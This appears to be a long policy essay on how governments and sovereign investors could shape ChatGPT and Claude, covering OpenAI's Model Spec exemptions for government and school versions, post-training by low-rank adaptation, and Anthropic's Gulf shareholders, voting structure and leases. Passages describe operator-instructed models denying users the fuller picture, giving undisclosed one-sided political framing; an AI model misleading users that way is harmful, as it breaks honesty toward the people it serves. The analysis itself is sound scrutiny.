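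The last two promises partly conflict, because leaving out one side of an argument changes the balance of the facts. The Model Spec of October 2025 handles this by barring localisation from overriding the binding rules "except as it relates to legal compliance" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI should therefore refuse if an Emirati minister merely asks it to drop a subject from the consumer product, but if a statute prohibits the subject, it should omit the subject and provide a notice. But the same government makes the laws, so it can turn many of its preferences into legal requirements. OpenAI could fight such a law or leave the market, but it has not promised to do either.

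### Which rules cover a government's version

Under the 2025 Spec, OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models, and organisations that run ChatGPT for their own staff, to follow the consumer promises, but does not require it. OpenAI reasons that the promises may not make sense in every setting, and that users can always turn to the consumer product for a transparent experience. The Emirati government's version for officials almost certainly falls under this exemption, because OpenAI does not offer it directly to consumers. Only the red lines and OpenAI's general usage policies would then be binding.

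An example in the Spec shows roughly how much a customer can change within those limits. A business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, the answer OpenAI marks as correct is a flat "No", followed by an argument against the policy. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It deliberately gives customers this latitude, although its usage policies forbid some forms of intentional deception. Under the same rule, a ministry could have its assistant defend Emirati foreign policy.

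Making the model refuse to discuss a subject is even easier. The Spec includes a principle that no topic is off limits. In its example, a user asks about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and both a refusal and an evasive answer about the square's architecture and history count as violations. But this principle is a guideline, the weakest kind of rule in the Spec, and a customer can override it even without an explicit instruction. The consumer promise protects only rules stronger than guidelines, so a person using the ordinary ChatGPT would have to rely instead on the rules about objectivity and lying, which also cover some omissions.

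The hardest case would be a government version that reaches the public, for example inside a ministry's app for paying fines and renewing visas. Because the ministry would be offering the service, on a plain reading the consumer promises would not apply, even if most of the country used the app. They would apply if OpenAI offered the same people the same chatbot under the ChatGPT name. The red line against manipulation would cover both cases, which makes its vagueness a more serious problem.

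OpenAI has since rewritten the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and the minimisation of harm (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 29 October 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old one and found the red-line principles unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same. The exemption for organisations is part of the red-line passage, so it presumably survives. Mowshowitz did notice that OpenAI's explanation of the purpose of its highest rules now puts more emphasis on not violating "applicable laws". If anything, this strengthens the position of a state that legislates compared with one that only invests.

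### One question by both routes

Albergotti illustrates the consumer route with a hypothetical country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content. He doesn't cite an Emirati statute. Suppose the UAE has such a ban, OpenAI's lawyers think it covers arguments for gay rights, and a Dubai resident asks the ordinary ChatGPT, "What are the main arguments for and against same-sex marriage?"

ChatGPT can describe the law on same-sex marriage in the UAE and in other countries. It then has to tell the user that it has left out the arguments in favour because Emirati law prohibits them. It can't deny that such arguments exist or invent a medical consensus against homosexuality, because either would change the substance of the facts. It is less clear whether it may present the arguments against same-sex marriage on their own. That would comply with the ban, but the answer would be one-sided, even with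 the notice. Leaving out both sides would be fairer but less informative.

Now a ministry adviser asks the government version the same question while preparing a minister for an interview with a foreign newspaper. The ministry has instructed the model to answer from the government's point of view. The adviser gets a fluent defence of the current law, perhaps with opposing arguments listed as points to rebut, and no notice that anything is missing. OpenAI would prefer the ministry to disclose the instruction but doesn't require it.

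This is fairly harmless when the user is an adviser who knows who wrote the instructions. It would be much less harmless if a school gave the same assistant to a sixteen-year-old. The adviser could also compare the answer with ordinary ChatGPT's, as OpenAI suggests, but inside the UAE ordinary ChatGPT would show only the notice that the arguments are missing, so the adviser would need another source to read them.

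On paper, the UAE can't obtain help with persecution by either route. Suppose the adviser uploads a list of social-media accounts and asks which of the owners support gay rights, so that the police can visit them. This crosses the red line on persecution and probably the one on surveillance, so both versions should refuse. In practice, refusal depends largely on whether the model can detect the purpose. If the adviser doesn't mention the police, a request to sort ten thousand posts by opinion looks like ordinary market research.

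### How post-training changes the framing

Training a separate frontier model for each country would cost far too much. According to Albergotti, OpenAI instead adds new layers to the existing model through post-training. He doesn't specify the technique, but low-rank adaptation, a widely used one, shows how a small addition can have a large effect.

Much of a model consists of large grids of weights. Engineers leave one of these grids, W, as it is and train two much smaller grids, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The adapted model then calculates with W + BA. If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers, while a B with 16 columns and an A with 16 rows together contain 320,000, or about 0.3% as many. The engineers collect examples of the answers they want and adjust B and A until the model is more likely to produce similar answers.

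So few numbers can be enough because the model can already write in many styles. Its first stage of training included official statements, opposition pamphlets, sermons and newspaper columns, and taught it to continue text in any of those styles. Post-training makes some of them more likely than others. A person familiar with the technique at OpenAI told Albergotti that a model can be tuned for a dialect this way, with subtle tweaks that make better use of language samples already in the training data. The same should be true of a political voice, although the source was speaking only about language.

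The result need not contain any false sentences. For a question about whether the UAE was right to establish relations with Israel in 2020, the examples could reward answers that open with trade figures and the government's reasons, and penalise those that open with Palestinian objections. The model would learn what to put first and what to leave for a subordinate clause. OpenAI's consumer promise about the balance of facts is therefore more valuable than a promise of accuracy alone, and its absence from the government version matters.

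The addition can stay separate from the global model. OpenAI can load it when a request comes from an Emirati ministry and leave it out for everyone else. The original weights don't change, so a student in Chile wouldn't notice any difference.

A local project could still affect the global model. OpenAI might reuse the Emirati training examples because good Gulf Arabic would be useful to customers in other countries, and those examples could bring some political framing with them. Once OpenAI has built the tools for one government, it will also probably find the next government's request easier to satisfy. More national versions would not alter the global model, but they could gradually reduce the number of people who use it.

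Separate additions also make the partner more dependent on the developer. An addition trained for one model's weights generally won't work with the next model's, so OpenAI would have to repeat the tuning and testing for each new model. If OpenAI stopped, the Emirati government would have a chatbot that still ran on an old model.

### The Estonian school version

Estonia, a country of about 1.4 million people with no Stargate campus, also has a localised ChatGPT. It incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. In February 2026, OpenAI was piloting it for students as part of ChatGPT Edu, its product for educational institutions, and was exploring pilots with other countries.

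This is probably a much more innocent kind of adaptation, but a curriculum is a government's decision about what children should learn, and some of it is political. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, while the Russian government maintains that Estonia joined voluntarily. A chatbot that follows the Estonian curriculum will presumably describe it as an occupation. Most historians would too, so the chatbot can do this without distorting the evidence. A curriculum that contradicted the evidence would be a harder test of OpenAI's rules.

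An institution that runs ChatGPT for its students appears to fall under the same exemption as a ministry that runs it for its staff. If so, the Estonian authorities have the same formal freedom to change the model's point of view as the Emirati ones. The two countries differ in what their governments want and in how easily people can object. An Estonian parent who dislikes the chatbot's version of history can complain to a free press and vote against the education minister.

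### Campus, custom or law

It is tempting to conclude that the UAE bought its own ChatGPT with a data centre. The comparison with other customers makes this doubtful.

| Version | What OpenAI or the customer adapts | What the other side brings |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for the public in the UAE | Omissions that the law requires | Users and a legal system |
| Emirati government version | Dialect, possibly content limits and political line | Custom, a campus and investment in OpenAI |
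| Estonian school version | Curriculum and teaching methods | Custom |
| ChatGPT Gov in the United States | Hosting and security | Custom |
| A business's own assistant | Tone, subject matter and point of view | Fees |

Law is enough to explain the changes to the public version. OpenAI intends to follow local restrictions wherever they exist, so a state with such a law and enough users to make the market worth keeping could get the same result without funding any data centres.

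OpenAI's usual practice of adapting products for customers could explain most of the UAE government's version of ChatGPT. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov for American agencies in January 2025, when the company already had some 90,000 users across federal, state and local governments, as reported in Arab News' *OpenAI tailors version of ChatGPT for US government* (2025). OpenAI presented that product as a way to speed up approval for handling sensitive data, so it is a precedent for adapting a product to a large customer but not for adapting its politics. A better comparison for the politics is a business that tells its assistant to oppose affirmative action, which any paying customer can do with a written instruction. Everything Albergotti's sources describe is within what OpenAI allows an ordinary company to do.

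There are no reports that OpenAI has given the UAE a consumer ChatGPT that leaves things out without telling users, or that it has changed the global model for the UAE. OpenAI refuses such concessions to other customers, so either one would suggest that the campus had brought the UAE extra influence. The UAE has received special attention from OpenAI's own engineers, but Estonia has had some of that too.

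According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*, OpenAI and G42 have been partners since October 2023, nineteen months before the campus was unveiled.

There are reasonable grounds to suspect that Emirati funding influenced OpenAI. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025 in a sale that valued the company at $500 billion. When Albergotti published his report, Altman was looking for another $50 billion, and Abu Dhabi was a likely source of some of it. OpenAI therefore had a strong reason to accommodate Abu Dhabi, and outsiders cannot separate the influence of the campus from that of the shares. OpenAI also published the 2025 Spec, which contains the exemption for organisations, five months after the two governments announced the campus, so it may have had partners like G42 in mind. But the exemption also covers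 every company that runs ChatGPT for its employees, which is a sufficient reason for having it.

Neither Estonia nor the American agencies are known to have asked for a model that favours their political views, so these cases can't show that a state without money would get one. A better test would be a request from a poor country with few users for OpenAI's engineers to train its government's views into a model. If OpenAI agreed, that would suggest the campus was irrelevant. If it refused after doing the same for the UAE, money would be the obvious explanation. No such case is public. On present evidence, the UAE probably didn't need the campus to get its adapted version, though the campus and the investment together may have helped it get one sooner.

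### Whether a state can control what it has adapted

Albergotti doubts that governments will achieve much, because he expects them to find AI models much harder to control than social media. A social network can search for a banned post and delete it, but a chatbot writes a new answer every time and may handle the same question differently. Users can also "jailbreak" a model, or trick it into ignoring its restrictions. People who dislike the official chatbot may switch to an open model. Some of these are becoming small enough to run on a phone, which leaves censors no central server to block, and dissidents could train their own versions to question the government.

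He also thinks most people want AI for productive work rather than for politically sensitive questions, so OpenAI and Anthropic will have plenty of customers either way. In his view, the immediate risk to a company that censors its model is bad press.

The Decoder's short commentary on Albergotti's report suggests a reply. People now encounter AI-generated text almost everywhere, so a slight shift in how it portrays a culture can matter for a long time. A government that wants to shape opinion can focus on the many people who ask an ordinary question, get a plausible answer and move on, even if a few determined dissidents use open models on their phones. Albergotti's point that most users don't care about politics therefore weakens his argument, because those users are unlikely to look for what an answer leaves out.

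His argument works best against attempts to suppress a particular fact, since one successful jailbreak can reveal it. It is weaker against a change of emphasis, which gives the user nothing obvious to jailbreak. It is weakest for a version that only officials use. Their employer issues the accounts and can probably inspect them, so they have little to gain by evading the restrictions. The letters, guidance and press releases they write with the chatbot may then reach the public with no sign of the model or its instructions.

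*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Amrani, 2026) asked why the UAE doesn't simply rely on its own language models. The country is still developing them, and *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) reported that Jais 3, an Emirati model for Arabic dialects, was unveiled in October 2026. The state could give its own model whatever politics it liked. The likely answer is that the Emirati models are less capable than ChatGPT, and that officials and residents would rather use the better one.

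That preference gives residents some protection while the global ChatGPT remains available, because they can compare its answers with those of the government version. OpenAI relies on the same comparison when it exempts organisations from its consumer promises. But the UAE, as the host state, could block the consumer product or make the government version the only way to reach public services. It could do either without owning a data centre.

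## Anthropic's sovereign-fund shareholders and who holds the votes

Abu Dhabi has so many roles in OpenAI's business that it is hard to tell how much influence each one gives it. Anthropic is a simpler case. It has taken money from the state funds of Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued against large data centres in the Gulf. Singapore's GIC is also becoming Anthropic's landlord, but the two Gulf funds have little to bargain with except their shares and the prospect of buying more.

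### From refusal to investment

In 2024 Anthropic declined Saudi money on national-security grounds, according to a CNBC report cited by The American Bazaar. The shares for sale belonged to FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange and early investor in Anthropic. An arm of Abu Dhabi's Mubadala bought about $500 million of them. According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic at first ruled out money from the whole region, but the FTX sale suggests that its firm objection was to Saudi Arabia. Mubadala's payment went to FTX's creditors, so Anthropic had still received no money from a Gulf state.

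In July 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. The message soon leaked, and WIRED published long extracts in *Leaked Memo: Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments After All*. In September, Qatar's QIA and Singapore's GIC joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round.

MGX later invested on a larger scale. Mubadala and G42 founded it in 2024, and Sheikh Tahnoun chairs it. In February 2026 MGX co-led a $30 billion round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and in May it joined a $65 billion round at a $965 billion valuation. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX already owned some shares before February and bought more when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November.

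That listing raised about $81.3 billion at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to Chong (2026), *‘IPO and beyond’*. By then GIC had taken part in three funding rounds in less than a year, and one of its managing directors called GIC one of Anthropic's largest investors.

### The reasoning in Amodei's memo

Amodei put the money available in the Middle East at $100 billion or more, and thought Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay among the leading developers without it. He accepted that the investments would probably enrich "dictators" and called this a real downside. But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

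He then said Anthropic would accept a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" but still opposed large training clusters in the Gulf, because an authoritarian government that controlled powerful AI hardware could use it for military dominance or to put pressure on democracies. MGX's shares in Anthropic give it no comparable power, since they don't provide hardware for running models and selling them wouldn't stop Claude from working.

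An investor who might join the next funding round has what Amodei called "soft power" in the memo, since the company would rather not disappoint it. He worried that Anthropic might not be able to raise the largest sums without agreeing to things it opposed, which seem to have involved data centres. He planned to see how much the funds would invest without such concessions, "and then hold firm if they ask". The passages WIRED published do not discuss Claude's answers.

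Amodei also defended the change of course. Anthropic had pushed for a rule against big data centres in the Middle East because, without one, each company would gain by building closer ties with the region's governments than its rivals had. He argued that, after failing to get the rule, Anthropic could reluctantly do what everyone else was doing without contradicting its earlier call for nobody to do it.

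This argument works for harms that will happen whatever Anthropic decides. If Abu Dhabi is going to have its 5 GW campus anyway, a small developer gains nothing by refusing its money in protest. The argument works less well for soft power over Anthropic itself, which arises only if Anthropic takes the money. Amodei's answer to that danger was resolve, which outsiders can't check as they can a voting rule.

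Anthropic's need for Gulf capital also looks smaller in hindsight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. Amodei could hardly have counted on this in July 2025, when the company was worth a small fraction of its present value. But it means that by the time MGX made its large investments, Anthropic could probably have raised the same money elsewhere. Since its listing, Anthropic can also raise money on the public market. It will still want investors who can put in very large sums to help meet its compute commitments, so some of the soft power remains.

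### How much the funds own

Before Anthropic's listing, GIC owned about 1% of the company after investing more than $4.5 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). Anthropic issued new shares in the listing, so GIC's stake has probably fallen to a little over 0.9% unless it bought more.

MGX's stake can be roughly estimated from its profit. A spokesperson put the unrealised gain at about $20 billion at the closing price on the first day of trading. That price valued Anthropic at just under $1.8 trillion, including shares that staff and others have yet to receive, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). The gain alone equals about 1.1% of that value, and the stake must be larger because it is worth the gain plus whatever MGX paid.

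If the share price has multiplied by *m* since MGX bought its stake, the gain is a fraction 1 − 1/*m* of the stake's present value. Judging by the announced valuations, the price had risen about fourfold since the February round and about 70% since the May round.

- If MGX had bought everything in February, its stake would be worth $20 billion ÷ 0.75, or about $27 billion. That is 1.5% of Anthropic.
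- If it had bought everything in May, the stake would be worth about $49 billion, or 2.7%. But MGX would then have paid $29 billion, nearly half of all the money in a round with many investors.

The true figure is therefore probably nearer the low end, perhaps 1.5% to 2%. QIA has no comparable public figure, but even if it owned as much as MGX, the three funds together would have about 5%. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a reading of the final prospectus, lists Amazon's stake as 14.6% and Google's as 13.4%.

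MGX has also invested in Anthropic's competitors. It co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, its fifth follow-on investment in that company, and joined a $20 billion round at xAI. It also owns shares in SpaceX, which is now xAI's parent company and rents computing capacity to Anthropic, so a very small part of Anthropic's rent comes back to Abu Dhabi. QIA has backed both Anthropic and xAI, and the Saudi company Humain has a stake in xAI.

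A fund with this spread of holdings can credibly tell any one developer that its next billion may go to a rival. It could also cite one company's concession when asking another for the same, which is the race to the bottom that Amodei described. But Anthropic has an obvious commercial reason to keep its training methods from a shareholder that owns part of OpenAI and xAI, and a fund can hardly bargain over post-training in detail without knowing how it works.

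### Who can outvote whom

Anthropic has five classes of stock, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes on its opening pages.

| Class | Holder | Vote on general matters | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary shareholders, including the public | 49.9% between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
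| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1%, from a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None, but it elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The general vote fills three of the board's seven seats, and the founders' single share is enough to decide all three. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors. Anthropic intends its trustees to be independent and to have no financial interest in the company. A fund that bought every Class A share on the market would still lose the general vote to the founders by 49.9% to 50.1%.

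The sovereign funds probably hold Class A shares, and the shares MGX bought in the public offering are certainly Class A. Because Amazon and Google own 28% of the company without votes, Class A makes up at most 72% of the stock. A fund with 1% of Anthropic, all in Class A, would have about 1.4% of the Class A votes, or 0.7% of the general vote. The fund could use these votes to express discontent, but could do little else with them.

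An investor also cannot easily gain control of the trust, because shareholders have no part in choosing its trustees. The existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. The trust has places for five trustees, one of which was vacant at the time of the final prospectus. Anthropic has announced Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, as one appointee.

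Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it would run the company only once enough founders had left. He also sees its purpose as good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Either way, a foreign state would need to persuade the founders, the staff and the trustees.

Amodei owns only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, but the special share gives the founders control, so they don't need investors' goodwill to keep their position. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The directors could lawfully refuse a fund's request, even a profitable one, if they thought granting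 it would make Claude less honest.

Even people whom investors can't vote out have reason to care about the share price, because a fall makes it more expensive to raise capital and to pay staff in stock. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a model's release would survive a missed revenue target. The same doubt applies to the authority to refuse a large customer or shareholder, although a fund with 1% or 2% can't move the price for long by itself.

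### Whether any fund has special rights

None of the five classes gives a sovereign fund a special power. Shortly before the listing, The Business Times named Spark Capital as the only venture firm known to have a seat on Anthropic's board. GIC, QIA and MGX have no publicly reported board seats or observers.

However, shareholders can also have rights outside their shares, as Anthropic's suppliers do. Google has promised a further $10 billion of financing that Anthropic can draw only under certain conditions, and other suppliers have contracts that govern what happens if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent. Zinner notes that having these rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to apply pressure. A contract can also restrict a shareholder, and Fortune (2026) reports that Google's agreement caps the size of its stake.

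A sovereign fund could have a private agreement of this kind. Large investors in private companies often receive financial reports and the right to join later funding rounds, although these rights usually end when the company goes public. A clause on Claude's behaviour would be far more unusual, and Anthropic would have had to consider whether the law required it to disclose the clause before selling shares to the public.

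GIC describes its role as more than financial. In a LinkedIn post reported by Chong, a GIC executive said the fund uses its global network and investment platform to support Anthropic's expansion. Introductions to customers and property deals are useful to Anthropic, and a company grows to value an investor who provides them. This gives the investor an ordinary commercial form of soft power that wouldn't appear in a prospectus.

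### Who writes Claude's constitution

Anthropic's staff write the constitution that sets out Claude's character. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who leads the company's character work, was the main author of the version published in January 2026, and Joe Carlsmith wrote large parts of it. Two founders, Chris Olah and Jared Kaplan, also contributed, and Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments. Anthropic does not list investors or governments among the authors, and the constitution gives them no right to approve changes.

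The constitution also ranks the parties whose instructions Claude should follow: Anthropic first, then the businesses and agencies that build on Claude, then users. A ministry that buys access therefore has the same standing as any other customer. Owning shares in Anthropic gives no standing, so MGX's chairman would be treated as a user if he typed a request into Claude.

When these parties disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final word. The stated reason is that the company is currently legally responsible for Claude, not that it has any special wisdom. The text also tells Claude never to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate and extreme power over society.

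These provisions would not stop Anthropic's management from making a formal decision to please an investor. Claude may object to an instruction it finds wrong, but the constitution asks it not to resist correction or retraining by the company. Protection against a foreign shareholder's influence therefore depends on the founders and the board, who control the official process.

The constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models and allows for specialised ones that don't fully fit it, so a version of Claude adapted for one government would not necessarily contradict it. A sovereign fund that wanted such a version would do better to approach Anthropic as a customer than as a shareholder.

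### American law and the funds' own code

A fund that asked for a formal say would also attract the US government's attention. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments in American companies for risks to national security. It can impose conditions on a deal, and the president can block the deal or order the investor to sell.

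CFIUS can review any investment that gives a foreigner control of an American business. The rules define control broadly, as the power to decide important matters whether or not the investor ever uses it, so a veto can be enough. For businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, the committee can also review a small stake if it brings any of the following:

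- a seat on the board, a seat as an observer, or the right to nominate someone to either;
- access to important technical information that is not public;
- involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about the critical technology, the infrastructure or the data.

Anthropic very probably falls within this group of businesses, if only because millions of people type personal information into Claude. Whether Claude counts as "critical technology" is less certain, since that term largely follows the export-control lists. The Biden-era chip rule would also have added the weights of the most advanced closed models to those lists, but Washington withdrew it.

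If MGX owned 2% of Anthropic and wanted more than a financial return, a board observer's seat would bring the investment under the committee's jurisdiction. Regular private briefings on how Anthropic trains Claude might do the same, as access to technical information. A right to comment on drafts of the constitution would look like involvement in decisions about the technology, which would count if Claude is on the list of critical technologies. A phone call from Sheikh Tahnoun to Amodei would not fall into any of these three categories.

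So the law discourages the kinds of influence that a fund could enforce but does not restrict soft power. It also gives both sides a reason to want the "purely financial" investment that Amodei described in his memo, because a small passive stake normally escapes review. But CFIUS protects American security, and it might not consider a change in how Claude describes Emirati politics a security matter. Its members also answer to an administration on good terms with Abu Dhabi. The fast-track programme for foreign investors, which Senate Democrats listed among the UAE's gains, was meant to speed up these reviews.

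A group of sovereign funds agreed the Santiago Principles, a voluntary code of 24 principles, in 2008 with help from the International Monetary Fund, after Western governments became worried that state investors would pursue political aims. Funds that adopt the principles commit to investing on economic and financial grounds and to disclosing any other considerations that guide them. If a fund uses its shareholder rights, it should do so to protect the financial value of its investment.

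GIC and QIA both belong to the international forum that maintains the code. MGX does not appear to be a member, but any developer that took "purely financial" seriously would expect the same of it. The forum can't fine or overrule anyone, so a breach would mainly damage a fund's reputation with other companies and governments.

The financial test is also easier to satisfy than it seems. A fund could argue that Claude would sell better in the Gulf if it were more polite about monarchies, so asking for politeness protects the value of the fund's shares. Amodei's stated position, that Anthropic would refuse unwelcome conditions, is stricter than the code.

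### The Pentagon dispute as a test of pressure

The most serious known attempt by a government to change what Claude may do came from the United States. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon were renegotiating a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

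When the talks broke down, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which he said would require every military contractor to cut commercial ties with the company. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei confirmed in March that Anthropic had received the formal designation, but said its legal scope was narrower than Hegseth had claimed. The scope mattered because Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest outside shareholders and suppliers of compute, are also military contractors. Under Hegseth's interpretation, Anthropic might have lost access to the machines Claude runs on.

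The Information reported that Anthropic vowed to fight the designation in court. But Reuters reported in early March that some of its investors were pressing the company to calm the dispute, and that Amodei had discussed it with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. Anthropic kept both restrictions. No public report describes GIC, QIA or MGX as taking part in the pressure.

Anthropic's $65 billion round closed less than three months after the designation, with GIC and MGX among the investors. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Hegseth had acted under two separate supply-chain laws, as *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* notes, so the ruling may not have settled the whole dispute. Anthropic still warned in its October filing of "political backlash"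 and disproportionate regulation over its views on safety, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026).

The American government's failure to change Anthropic's position is some reason to think that a Gulf fund with 2% of the stock has no chance of doing so. The founders accepted a large and immediate risk to the business, against the advice of some investors, over two restrictions that affected few of their customers. An investor who asked for a politically slanted Claude would be asking for a change that affected nearly all customers.

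But the Pentagon made its demand in public, which helped Anthropic to resist. Refusing brought the company admiration and new customers, and giving in would have embarrassed it. Anthropic could also go to court, because the law forbids a government to punish a company for its opinions. It would have no such remedy against a fund that declined to join the next funding round. The dispute therefore offers little evidence of how Anthropic would respond to a private request from an investor who made no explicit threat.

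The dispute was also about permitted uses rather than Claude's values in general. If Anthropic had given way, Claude would have given a teacher asking about a port strike the same answer as before.

### The Intercept's criticism

In June 2026, The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* accused Anthropic of a double standard. In May, the company had published a policy paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI so that authoritarian governments can't set its terms. The paper discussed China's use of AI for censorship and repression at length but didn't mention that an authoritarian monarchy owned part of Anthropic.

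MGX has a fairly direct link to surveillance. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun, is the UAE's national security adviser. Researchers and journalists have connected him and G42 to the hacking of dissidents' phones and to ToTok, a messaging app that reportedly let the Emirati state monitor its users. The Intercept also found internet records showing that G42 and MGX had set up their systems to let staff use Anthropic's tools.

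The article concedes that MGX's stake is probably small and its influence limited, so the criticism doesn't depend on any change to Claude. The criticism in its strongest form is that Anthropic asks the public to trust it with a dangerous technology because of its values, while sharing the profits with a state whose conduct it condemns elsewhere. Those profits now include MGX's $20 billion gain, which Abu Dhabi can spend on anything, including surveillance. Amodei admits most of this in his memo. Matthew Tokson, a law professor quoted in The Intercept, concludes that Anthropic's arguments against authoritarianism reflect a cynical policy position more than sincere conviction.

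That is a good objection to the company's rhetoric, but it is separate from the claim that the UAE influences Anthropic. The best evidence for influence is that the policy paper doesn't mention the UAE. A company hoping for another investment has a reason to take its examples of repression from other countries, even if nobody asks it to. But China is also the only authoritarian state whose models and chips come close to rivalling America's, which is reason enough for a paper about the AI race to concentrate on it. The internet records are weaker evidence, since they are consistent with employees using Claude to write emails and suggest that G42 and MGX are customers.

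Claude's own answers would be better evidence. A researcher could ask versions released before and after the 2025 and 2026 funding rounds about torture in Emirati prisons, migrant labour in Qatar or press freedom in Singapore, and ask the same questions about states that own no Anthropic shares. If the answers became softer only for the investor states, the change would be hard to explain innocently. The Intercept reports no such comparison and no example of a slanted answer.

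The memo also shows that the concession Amodei most feared was a large training cluster in the Gulf, which can be checked against Anthropic's later compute deals. The announcement of the May 2026 round, which GIC (2026) republished, lists Anthropic's new sources of compute: up to 5 GW from Amazon, 5 GW of Google's chips, and access to SpaceX's Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. It names no Gulf data-centre owner, even though MGX was investing in the round.

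## Theseus Infrastructure: Singapore's state fund as Anthropic's landlord

On 10 August 2026, three months after that round, Anthropic announced Theseus Infrastructure with GIC, a Singaporean state fund, and Macquarie Asset Management, part of an Australian financial group. Theseus will develop and operate data centres and lease them to Anthropic. The first sites will be mainly in the United States.

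According to the joint press release published by Macquarie (2026), GIC and funds managed by Macquarie will own Theseus and supply most of the equity for each project. Equity is the money that owners put in themselves and lose first if a project fails. Macquarie, GIC and Anthropic will look for sites together, and Theseus will design each building around Anthropic's needs. Anthropic will be the "anchor tenant", or main tenant, under long-term agreements, and will cover any rise in local electricity prices that the sites cause.

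The release gives no sum of money, capacity, location or date. Dina notes in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (2026) that Bloomberg's report on the venture had no figures either. The partners also left out how GIC and Macquarie divide the ownership, who supplies the rest of the equity and how much Theseus will borrow.

The release also doesn't mention chips. Theseus will probably own the land, the building and the power and cooling equipment, while Anthropic obtains the chips elsewhere. GIC would then be Anthropic's landlord for the facility but not for the chips. This arrangement would match a strategy in Anthropic's prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes how Anthropic secures buildings early and commits to the chips later, when the space is nearly ready.

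### How a data-centre lease works

Theseus has not published a lease, so most of these steps reflect only usual industry practice. Anthropic's other contracts show some of the terms it has accepted.

The tenant normally signs the lease before construction starts. The landlord sets up a separate company for the site and takes the lease to lenders, who may advance three-quarters of the cost because they expect the rent to repay them. If they doubt the tenant's ability to pay, a financially stronger company has to guarantee the rent. Dina reports that Google guarantees $44 billion of rent on buildings it will not own. Forkast describes a $1.3 billion letter of credit from J.P. Morgan backing another of Anthropic's reported deals.

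During construction, the landlord usually bears the risk of delays and higher costs, and passes part of it to the builder through a fixed-price contract. If the building is late, the tenant gets a discount, and after a final deadline it can end the lease. The tenant pays for changes it requests. At this stage, GIC and Macquarie could lose money, and Anthropic could lack capacity it had counted on.

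Rent starts when the landlord hands over the building, often in phases. Two comparable leases suggest a price:

- Anthropic will pay $19 billion over 20 years for 401 MW in Kentucky, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*.
- An unnamed AI developer will pay $9.1 billion over 20 years for 191 MW in Texas, according to Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease*. Bloomberg identified the tenant as Anthropic, as The Block's *Riot Platforms stock jumps 25% after-hours on $9.1 billion AI deal* (2026) reports.

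Both cost about $2.4 million per megawatt per year. The Texas lease has options for ten more years that would bring the total to $16.1 billion. Each extra year would cost about $3.7 million per megawatt, roughly what the rent would reach if it rose by 3% annually. The tenant usually pays for electricity, insurance and maintenance in addition to rent. Some of Anthropic's power and data-centre contracts are "take-or-pay", so it owes the money even if it doesn't use the capacity.

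A tenant defaults if it becomes insolvent, loses its guarantor, fails to pay overdue rent within a short grace period, or fails to fix a serious breach. The landlord can then end the lease, look for a new tenant and claim the lost rent. An ordinary lease has no term about what the tenant's software outputs. A clause requiring lawful use might cover Claude's answers, but only if a court had already found them unlawful.

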